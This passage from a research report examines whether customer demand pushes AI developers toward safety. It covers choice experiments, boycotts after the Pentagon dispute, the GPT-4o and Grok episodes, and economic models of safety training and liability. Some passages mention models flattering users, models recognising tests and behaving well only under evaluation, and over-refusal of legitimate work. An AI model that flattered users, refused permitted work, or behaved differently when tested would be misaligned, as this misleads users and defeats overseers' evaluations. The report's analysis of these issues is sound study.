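However, the two explanations overlap, because an agent that understands what a programmer meant is both better at coding and better aligned. In *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) found that something other than price and test scores kept customers with Claude. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60% on a coding test, compared with Gemini's 73%. Customers still used Claude more, although Google had at first limited access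 to Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that the tests missed. Dependable behaviour could be one of those qualities.

We can't tell from market share whether buyers value safety, because Anthropic sells capability and safety together. Suppose one group of buyers cares only about capability and another gives capability and safety equal weight. In the standard model of choice, the two groups could buy the leading AI model equally often, as the first row of this invented example shows.

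| The model compared with its rival | Share choosing it if buyers value only capability | Share choosing it if buyers value both equally |
|---|---|---|
| One point better on capability and on safety | 73% | 73% |
| One point better on capability, equal on safety | 73% | 62% |
| One point better on capability, one point worse on safety | 73% | 50% |

A developer that saw a 73% share in the first case could not tell which kind of customer it had, even with more or better market data from that case. It would have to cut its safety work, as in the second and third cases, and see whether customers left.

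### Experiments that could separate the reasons

Researchers can create the missing cases with a discrete choice experiment, which would ask buyers to choose between pairs of imaginary models. They would set each model's coding ability, price and safety record at random, so that a model with excellent coding had a poor safety record as often as a good one. Leaving the developers' names off half of the pairs would show how much of Claude's appeal comes from Anthropic's reputation. If 300 buyers each saw eight pairs, the researchers would have 2,400 choices, enough to detect all but small effects.

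The safety record would need at least two parts, one for leaks of the buyer's data and one for harmful behaviour that the buyer would never notice. A consumer experiment shows why. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose between subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company handled their conversations. They would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop the company from training models on them. A survey that asked about "privacy" would have missed this difference, and the "security and compliance" category in Menlo's survey could hide differences just as large.

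Zou's participants did not spend real money, so hypothetical bias probably inflates these amounts. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This may be partly because about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations. Those who knew took more steps to protect themselves than equally worried people who did not know.

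Consumers also trust one developer more but mostly use another's assistant. Among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. Some users may have had good reasons for their choice, such as price or habit, but trust clearly did not decide it for most.

People seem willing to pay to find out about risks to themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment with 610 people that simulated an online shop with an optional AI feature that might leak personal data. Participants could spend real money on a label that revealed whether an AI system had data security problems. On average, they offered slightly more than the label was worth to them financially. This lends some support to the idea that buyers want to know which product is safer, though the label was perfectly accurate,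 unlike any current test of alignment.

Experiments have come closer to measuring demand for AI safety, but they have not measured what people would pay for it. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* measured how 829 people in four countries valued 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational AI. It combined safety, security and harm prevention into one principle, which was less popular than the top three, privacy, fairness and transparency. The largest group of participants, 47%, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, which includes legal liability. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) describes a larger planned experiment, in which about 5,000 US adults would choose between public and private AI assistants. It lists provider type, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee as features of the assistants, but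 not safety.

No one appears to have published a choice experiment measuring what organisations would give up for a safer model. A developer, an investor or a large customer could run one for much less than the $7 million that the average company in the a16z survey spends on language models. Until someone does, researchers have to look for events that changed buyers' view of a developer's safety without changing what its models could do, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

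## How customers react to safety disputes and incidents

When a dispute suddenly changes how customers see a developer's safety but its models stay the same, customers' reaction can be better evidence of what they value than market share.

### Comparing before and after

Sales can change for many reasons in the same week, so researchers compare the affected company with a rival that had no part in the event:

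effect = (change at the affected company) − (change at the rival).

The subtraction removes anything that changed demand for both companies, such as a weekend. It assumes that their sales would otherwise have moved together.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% and those of Claude rose 51% on Saturday 28 February 2026, a day after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9%. If Gemini's growth shows what would have happened without the dispute, the dispute lowered ChatGPT's download growth by 22 percentage points that day and raised Claude's by 42. But some people leaving ChatGPT probably chose Gemini. If they account for all of Gemini's growth above its usual 2% a day, the baseline should be 2%, and the effects become a 15-point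 decrease for ChatGPT and a 49-point increase for Claude.

Publicity can also distort the comparison, because some of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend may have first heard of it through news of the dispute. Product releases around the same time can distort it too. Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing memory into Claude, which made it easier to switch. Surges may also fade within days, so researchers need months of data on use or payments as well as downloads.

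### The Pentagon and two limits on Claude

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company thought mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Its objection to autonomous weapons was instead about model behavior, because it thought current models were too unreliable for that use.

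Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours later (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). The contract OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but only in the cloud, where OpenAI can check for forbidden uses. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that these protections were weaker than OpenAI had suggested. Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

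Neither company's models changed that weekend, so this event comes closest to the ideal test.

### Consumers added Claude and mostly kept ChatGPT

US users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday, and one-star reviews rose 775%, according to Lee. The starting numbers are unstated, so these increases can't show what share of users left. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the fall was probably due to the weekend.

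The rush to download Claude was short. Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT led every day after that until at least June. Deletions of ChatGPT peaked later, in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times their average. In April they were still 132% higher than a year earlier, down from 413% in March (Shopifreaks, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April*, 2026).

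Monthly figures from the app-data company Apptopia give a better idea of how many people changed their habits. The table shows each app's share of daily US users among seven chatbot apps.

| App | January 2026 | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 25% | 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% |

ChatGPT lost about three points of market share in February, almost entirely before the boycott, and about three more in March, so the boycott had no visible effect on how fast its share fell. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that the whole market grew 5% in March, so ChatGPT's daily US users fell by only about 3%. That loss equaled 1.4% of February's market, while Claude's gain equaled 6.5%. Unless ChatGPT replaced many of the people it lost, most of Claude's new users can't be people who abandoned ChatGPT.

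Many people used both Claude and ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January (Apptopia's June brief). ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days (Apptopia's July brief).

Claude's growth lasted longer than the boycott. Its share reached 13.1% in April and 16.6% in July, then fell to 14.4% in August, when monthly downloads were 57% below their March peak (Apptopia's September brief). The dispute doesn't explain all of this growth, since Claude's share had already more than doubled in February. In its March brief, Apptopia attributes the rise largely to a better product and advertising campaigns. According to Huang, Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier.

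*Pathways to AGI* suggests the surge may show that Anthropic's mission and its market are better aligned than critics assumed. Some new users paid, since Claude's US subscription revenue through the app rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, or 60% over the two days. But they got a capable assistant for their money, and anyone could try Claude free. The boycott shows that many people would favour a developer whose conduct they admired when it cost them almost nothing.

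### Businesses hardly reacted

Ramp's index of the share of its business customers paying each developer shows a smaller effect. Anthropic's share rose 4.9 points in February (Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Now Wins 70% of First-Time Enterprise AI Buyers* (2026)), 6.3 points in March (Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026)) and 3.8 points in April (Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026)). The March gain was about two points above the average of the February and April gains, and that difference is a reasonable upper guess at the dispute's immediate effect.

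OpenAI's share fell 1.5 points in February, barely changed in March, and fell 2.9 points in April. Some of April's fall could be a delayed boycott by businesses that waited for their subscriptions to run out, but Ramp discusses it in terms of price and performance. Anthropic's lead was about two points in both April and May, so businesses did not keep moving towards it at the same rate.

The dispute also gave some businesses a reason to leave Anthropic. The government could have barred military contractors from using Claude, although Dario Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the formal designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. A judge then temporarily blocked the designation. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off", but some contractors may have left while admirers of Anthropic joined, which Ramp's total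 wouldn't show. Ramp could check by comparing its customers with defence contracts to similar firms without them.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon was also a dissatisfied customer, and it wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. Besides switching suppliers, the government can label a supplier a security risk and tell other organisations to avoid it. No published data series appears to show how much federal spending moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

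Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts OpenAI's Pentagon deal at $200 million. Customers that each spend over $1 million a year on Claude together bring Anthropic more than $1 billion a year. Refusing would have been much harder for a developer that depended on one government agency.

Public pressure then led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract. The amendment forbade domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that used personal data bought from companies, and required a separate agreement before the National Security Agency could use OpenAI's models (Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash*). This is the clearest change in a developer's conduct after any of these events. It fits Hirschman's account of voice, since OpenAI learned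 exactly what people objected to. However, journalists and campaigners were complaining at the same time, so the change can't be credited to customers alone. The amendment also changed what the government could do with OpenAI's models, not how OpenAI trained them.

### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

In 2025, OpenAI's customers demanded the return of GPT-4o, a model that critics thought too flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that an update earlier in 2025 had made GPT-4o flatter users so much that many called it unusable, and that OpenAI reversed the update after a week. Flattery is also a safety problem, because a model that agrees with everything may encourage a user's delusions.

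OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it promoted as better at programming and less prone to hallucination. Many users had become attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly announced that paying users could use GPT-4o again. In October, he promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

The product's safety changed along with its other qualities, so the comparison can't separate customers' reactions to each. Those who wanted GPT-4o back may have missed its warmth but disliked its flattery. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people cancelled or subscribed because of the change, so the size of the reaction is unknown. The reaction lasted long enough to influence a new version about two months later.

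These complaints quickly led OpenAI to remove the extreme flattery, but they corrected only what users disliked. Milder flattery that users enjoy would draw few complaints and might make them more willing to pay. A company that runs a chatbot for the public could also be tempted to keep mild flattery if its customers return more often to an assistant that agrees with them.

### Grok gained users during a scandal

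Sexualised images that people had made with Grok caused a scandal in early 2026. The harm fell mainly on the people in the images, who weren't necessarily customers, so the scandal was a test of how customers respond to risks to other people.

Grok's share of daily US chatbot users rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January, according to *ChatGPT Market Share Falls to 45% While Google Gemini Climbs to 25%* (Blacker, 2026). It had been gaining about 1.3 points a month since September, so January's gain was more than twice the usual. Gemini's share was stable over the same months. Publicity about the scandal may have attracted users to Grok, including some who wanted to make the kind of images involved, and new users outnumbered any who left in disgust.

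Grok's share fell in March, and its daily US users dropped 28.2% between April and June, mostly because casual users left (Apptopia). This may have been a delayed reaction to the scandal, but the decline began in the same month as Claude's surge, and a growing share of Grok users also used Claude. If the developer had restricted image-making by then, some people might also have left because Grok had become safer. Daily use grew again in August after the release of Grok 4.6.

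There is less evidence on businesses. Ramp's updates for March and April give no figure for Grok's developer, now SpaceXAI, so they can't show what happened between the scandal and the company's rapid growth in October. Investors marked SpaceXAI down in November after a Democratic election victory because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration, but Kharazian saw no evidence that business customers would leave over politics.

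### Anthropic's pause

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares were due to start trading the next day (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week*, 2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

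No usable series yet shows how customers reacted to the statement or the pause. Ramp's latest figures are for October, and the first full month after the announcement is December. The December figures will matter because customers who stay with Anthropic now could go without a better model that a rival sells, whereas ChatGPT users who switched to Claude in March gave up little. First-time buyers will be the best test, since they have no contract or habit keeping them with Anthropic.

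Customers' earlier behaviour suggests that Anthropic would lose some business during a long pause. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies regularly change vendors when new models come out. In September, Anthropic was considering a release to counter OpenAI's momentum, soon after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

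Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors seemed to approve of the pause. They may have expected customers to reward caution, Anthropic to spend less on computing, or governments to restrain its rivals. Some of the news was old, since the prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month to improve protection against theft and warned that safety measures could affect revenue growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). To isolate the effect of the pause, an analyst would at least have to subtract that day's rise in other AI companies' shares.

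Amodei argues in the same essay that "market-like forces" spread good practice between developers. His main example is recruitment, where people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice decided their choice, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, which implies that customers did not fully make up for those losses.

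### Refusals and other inconveniences

Customers may resent a safety measure that gets in the way of legitimate work. If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate ones, as with false alarms in security. Most people who notice the filter will then have a reason to complain.

No published data series appears to link such refusals to lost customers. A developer could produce one by giving a random half of its customers a filter with fewer false alarms and comparing the two groups' spending six months later.

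The complaints researchers have counted are often about inconveniences other than refusals. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release to get an adverse reaction. One of the main themes was a new weekly usage limit, which could cut people off mid-task. In spring 2026, Ramp named high costs, outages, usage limits and worse results as threats to Anthropic's lead, but did not mention refusals.

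A disagreement over data storage is closer to a conflict over safety. According to Kitson, Anthropic's Fable model struggled because of its price and strict data storage requirements, and the company faced criticism for keeping users' data for 30 days. Kitson doesn't say why Anthropic kept the data. If the purpose was to detect misuse, some customers rejected a measure that protected other people because it increased the risk to their own data.

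### Safety, politics or ethics

Customers moved towards the developer with stricter limits in only one of these events, and even then many consumers kept both products. Among businesses, the extra movement was about two percentage points in one month. In one of the other two completed events, users demanded an older model that critics had faulted, and in the other, large numbers of users turned to an app during a scandal.

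The reaction to the Pentagon deal may have been more about politics and ethics than safety. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios, so downloading Claude was also a way to oppose him. The Center for AI Safety's organisers point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026, the same month as the dispute. That gave customers who cared mainly about safety a reason to hesitate over Claude, but its downloads doubled in two days. Most of those customers had probably never heard of the commitments, while the dispute over surveillance and weapons was front-page news.

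Download data could help separate these motives. If Claude's surge was much larger in areas that voted against Trump, even after allowing for age, income and earlier use of AI, politics probably drove a lot of it. If the surge was equally large everywhere, safety and ethics would be stronger explanations. Researchers could then ask new subscribers why they switched, without suggesting any reasons, and count how many mentioned unreliable weapons and how many mentioned surveillance.

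## How much safety the market would pay for

Even customers who wanted safety, could tell which AI model was safer and were happy to pay for it would at some point stop paying for more, because each improvement tends to cost more than the last and prevent less harm. Economists have worked out roughly where a profit-seeking company would stop spending on safety and which harms it would pay to prevent.

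### Why a sensible company accepts some losses

Computer security is the simplest case. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In one of their numerical examples, the company expects to lose $400,000 if it does nothing. Spending $100,000 halves that loss to $200,000. Halving it again would cost another $200,000 and save only $100,000, so the company should stop at $100,000 and accept the remaining risk.

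The company in this example spends 25% of its original expected loss. Under two broad sets of assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Other assumptions can justify spending as much as the whole expected loss, so the 37% limit doesn't always hold. Still, a buyer that pays for only some of the safety on offer may be well informed and careful.

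This calculation includes only the company's own losses. If the company bore a tenth of the $400,000 and its customers bore the rest, its first dollar of spending would save it only 40 cents, so it would spend nothing. Under the second set of assumptions, with the same $400,000 at stake, a company would also spend nothing on a weakness so serious that an attack had more than about a 70% chance of success, because reducing such a high chance would cost too much. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses.

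### Who does the safety training

With AI, the developer and its customers can both work on safety. The economic model by Tsoy has one AI developer, the provider, and several competing firms that use its AI. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for its own use.
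4. The firms compete for customers.

Tsoy uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay its AI provider for safer AI or train the chatbot further on its own data. The provider loses nothing directly when a chatbot fails, but it can charge more for AI that fails less often.

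A firm's costs follow this formula, where ^ means "to the power of":

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

- *c* is the firm's cost of supplying one unit of its product, such as a holiday booking, including the cost of safety failures.
- *a* is what that cost would be if the AI were perfectly trained.
- *b* is the extra cost of failures if nobody did any additional safety training.
- *k* is the amount of safety training that the firm does.
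- *n* is the amount that the provider does, plus one to represent how safe the AI was to begin with.
- ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's own work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly failures become rarer as training increases.

Gordon and Loeb used the same kind of formula for security breaches. In Tsoy's version, the firm's most profitable amount of training is

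*k*∗ = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ), where *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

*A* is the amount by which the firm's profit falls for each dollar added to *c*, and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of training. *k*ₘ is the total amount of training at which one more unit would cost the firm as much as it would save. If the provider does less training than *k*ₘ, the firm makes up the difference. Otherwise, the firm does none.

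### An example with invented numbers

Suppose β is 1, so that doubling total training halves the failures. Suppose also that a unit of training costs $1,000 and *bA* is $10 million. Then *bA*/λ is 10,000 and *k*ₘ is its square root, 100. The hundredth unit saves the firm about $1,010. The next would save about $990, less than it costs, so the firm stops.

| Situation | Provider's effective contribution (*n*^ρ) | Each firm's own training | Total |
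|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The provider does more | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The provider does much more | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Firms bear only a tenth of the harm | 39 | 0 | 39 |

When the provider's effective contribution rises from 60 to 80, the firms cut their own training from 40 to 20, and the AI that their customers use is no safer. If ρ is one half, that rise requires the provider to increase its training from 3,600 units to 6,400. A developer could truthfully announce 78% more safety training without preventing any failures. The firms could still gladly pay for it, because they would have less training to do themselves. Safety improves only if the provider's contribution goes above 100.

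If the firms bear only a tenth of the harm and other people bear the rest, *b* falls by nine-tenths and *k*ₘ falls to about 32. Firms will also pay less for safer AI, so the provider has less to gain. If its costs stay the same, it cuts its contribution from 60 to 39, and the firms add nothing because 39 is already more than they want. Failures are then about 2.6 times as common as before.

### What competition does

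Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and it doesn't count their loss when deciding how much to invest. If five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1), each firm's total investment in safety is 100, compared with about 65 if they all cooperated to maximise profit. The best total for the firms and their customers together would be about 104, leaving aside any harm that accidents do to the customers. Competition therefore brings safety investment close to the best level for everyone in the market, as long as the harm falls on the firms.

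More competitors don't always mean more safety, though. If two firms shared the same market instead of five, each would have more sales to protect and would raise its total from 100 to about 121. Adding firms also gives the provider more reason to do safety training, since that training benefits all of them. With enough firms, the provider may do so much that the firms do none of their own.

The provider may still do too little, because it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it receives half of what its training saves the five firms, through higher fees, and each unit of its own training costs about $21. Raising its effective contribution from 60 to 80 would cost it about $58,000 and save the firms $20,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The provider would get back $50,000, so it would lose about $8,000 even though the industry as a whole would gain about $42,000. The firms would be better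 off if they paid for the extra training together, but each one bargains separately.

In this example, the provider's reluctance raises costs but doesn't reduce safety, because the firms do the missing training. In other cases, firms may be unable to do it. A travel agency can teach its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it probably can't find out whether the underlying AI has unintended goals, let alone remove them. If the provider were the only one able to do the training, it would stop at an effective contribution of about 84, compared with about 106 if it could capture the whole benefit. Underinvestment by developers is therefore a bigger problem for alignment than for ordinary mistakes that customers can correct.

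Tsoy found that providers invest more in safety when they charge a subscription than when they charge by the token, because per-token charges make firms use the AI less. In the five-firm example, charging by the token would reduce the provider's reward for safety work by about 14%.

### Standards that make AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) concluded in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety. In their economic model, a provider builds general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies agree in advance how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

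In the simplest case they share it equally. The provider brings safety up to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale, and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below its current level, the provider stops doing any safety work because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 with or without help. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. The provider's profit rises by 31%, while the specialist's almost disappears. With these figures, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter.

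The regulator gets a much better result by setting standards for both companies. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. They wouldn't do this voluntarily because the specialist would earn more by cutting back once the provider had done its share. A rule lets each company rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

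Large customers could make the same mistake as the regulator. If hospitals required every supplier of screening software to pass a modest safety test, the developer of the underlying AI could leave the safety work to the suppliers. The standard that dissatisfied customers had demanded would then have made the product slightly less safe.

Tsoy did not find this effect in a model where a minimum standard for firms either changes nothing or increases safety training. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses simpler costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of the revenue first, so the provider earns nothing extra by saving the specialist work. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the AI, so it can charge firms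 for the work it has saved them. Standards for the firms that supply customers are therefore more likely to backfire where developers have long revenue-sharing contracts than where they can raise their prices after improving safety.

### Limits of these calculations

Tsoy's main results are for a market with one provider. Adding more providers lowers their fees but leaves the amount of safety training unchanged, as long as firms find it somewhat difficult to switch. If switching were effortless, competition would remove the providers' profit. Safety would generally be lower where firms used open-weight models, because no provider would do extra training on behalf of all of them.

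A more serious limit is that Tsoy assumes safety training never makes AI less useful. Tsoy reasons that firms have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness, and extra training only brings the AI closer to it. In practice, safety training can make AI refuse legitimate work. In the example, if each $1,000 unit of training also cost the firm $500 in lost work, *k*ₘ would fall from 100 to about 82.

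Customers can even want qualities that make AI less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests. A company choosing a friendly assistant for its customers could therefore easily pick a more dangerous model.

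These calculations don't include the race to release new AI first. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Safety would then cost much more than the training alone. For example, if a developer spends $10 million on tests and loses $200 million in sales during the delay, the total cost is $210 million.

Tsoy also assumes that firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. The biggest omission is catastrophe. The formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with training, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to a disaster that has never happened.

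### Harm to people outside the sale

Bengio and colleagues describe harm to third parties as a market failure, in which a product costs less to develop than it costs society as a whole. Their example is AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer most of the harm, but neither the person making the images nor the company selling the AI has to pay for it. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, affects many people slightly or is difficult to trace.

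Such harm enters Tsoy's calculation only if it costs the firms something, for instance through fines or damage to their reputations. When an AI has several safety problems, companies base the amount of training for each on how much that problem costs them. In the earlier example, a problem that would cost the firms $10 million without any training gets 100 units. One that does the same total harm but would cost the firms only $100,000 gets 10. A developer can therefore spend very little on reducing some of the most harmful behaviour, even when customers pay generously for safety.

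This separation does not fully hold for alignment, because training an agent to follow its instructions can also protect outsiders, unless the person giving the instructions intends harm.

### Three failures

An agent that deletes its owner's data is the kind of failure that the market handles best. The owner suffers the loss, usually notices it and can tell the developer exactly what happened. Even so, add-on protection can replace a safer model. A backup that removed 90% of the damage would reduce *k*ₘ from 100 to 32, just as passing 90% of the damage to strangers would. But the backup prevents most of the harm, so the lower demand for safety training is no cause for concern.

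A fraudster who uses AI is a customer too, and would pay more for a less safe model. Honest customers gain almost nothing when their own supplier's model refuses to help with fraud, and they may suffer when it wrongly refuses their requests. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. A developer would therefore find it hard to estimate how much harm its own model does.

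Banks are a partial exception, since they often have to reimburse the victims and also buy a lot of AI. But a bank that switches to a model with better safeguards does nothing to stop fraudsters from using another one. It would have to persuade the developers of the models fraudsters use to add better safeguards, perhaps by joining other banks to require this in their contracts. Each bank would still be tempted to let the others pay, since it would benefit from less fraud either way.

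The market is worst at dealing with AI that behaves well only during testing. A company might pay a lot for AI without this fault, but no developer can yet prove that it has removed it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before a release.

More money could even make this problem harder to see. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of tasks, and its developer trains it until it misbehaves in only 0.01% of tests. If the AI has just learned to recognise the tests, it still misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. Customers would pay for a hundredfold improvement they had not received, and rival developers would have to match the test score to win them back. Tsoy's formula can't describe this case because it assumes that more safety training always makes real failures rarer.

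### Making companies pay for the harm

Legal liability could give companies a financial reason to care about strangers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) outlines two legal routes: product liability, which makes a developer pay for harm caused by a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense. The legal scholars it cites expect both to encourage safer design. Fines could have the same effect, and European authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

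In the example, partial liability would increase safety: the total amount that firms want rises from 32 when they bear a tenth of the harm to 50 when they bear a quarter and 71 when they bear half. Courts could also make up for victims who never sue. If one victim in four won compensation, awarding each successful victim four times the loss would give firms the same incentive as compensating every victim in full.

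Liability can also help where customers can't judge safety. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, describes firms that spend too little on security because their clients can't observe it. A law that makes the firms bear their clients' losses leads them to spend the right amount. Similarly, an AI developer that had to pay for hidden failures would have a reason to look for them before anyone else noticed.

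How much harm the companies pay for in total may matter more than which company is liable. Tsoy found that moving existing liability from firms to the provider changes only the provider's fees, which rise to cover its extra costs. New liability increases safety training if the training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, liability mainly makes AI less profitable, which can reduce spending on safety.

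*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the EU will extend product liability to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, making the maker liable even if it was not at fault. The maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. Most victims of fraud lose money, so the new rules would do little for them. A business whose agent makes an expensive mistake will still depend on its contract, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by JPMorgan's own agent.

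A separate EU proposal on AI liability might have filled some of these gaps, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the case for trying again and the difficulty of deciding who in the supply chain is responsible. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

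Liability works only if victims can show who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof" problem to start-ups that sell legal advice from AI. A company with $2 million has no more financial reason to avoid a $50 million loss than a $2 million one, since either would bankrupt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence of this problem among the largest AI developers. But it considers them unlikely to be liable for some harms from interactions among many AI agents, because victims would struggle to prove the cause.

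Large developers could still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, pointed out that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the whole economy. If that AI caused human extinction, no court would hold them liable. The expert concluded that developers have reason to rush and spend too little on safety.

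Where liability does work, it can create the demand that the market-pressure argument needs, but that demand doesn't come from customers' discontent. A company that expects to pay for injuries will want safer AI even if its staff are happy with the AI they have. Researchers could use the new EU rules to estimate how much demand liability creates. They could check whether companies that sell health agents under their own brands in the EU are more likely than similar companies elsewhere to move to safer models or pay for more testing after 9 December. EU countries that adopt the rules late could provide another comparison; Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

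## Five earlier cases of customer discontent

People complained about dangerous, unreliable or exhausting products long before AI, and some of those complaints are old enough for their results to be known. This section compares five US cases: Microsoft's web server, CrowdStrike's security software, cars, electronic health records and nuclear power. For each case, it covers who was unhappy, who bought the product, whether buyers could find and recognise a safer one, what buyers did, and what changed the product. Customers seldom left because of safety, but in four of the five cases suppliers changed how they made or ran the product.

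### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

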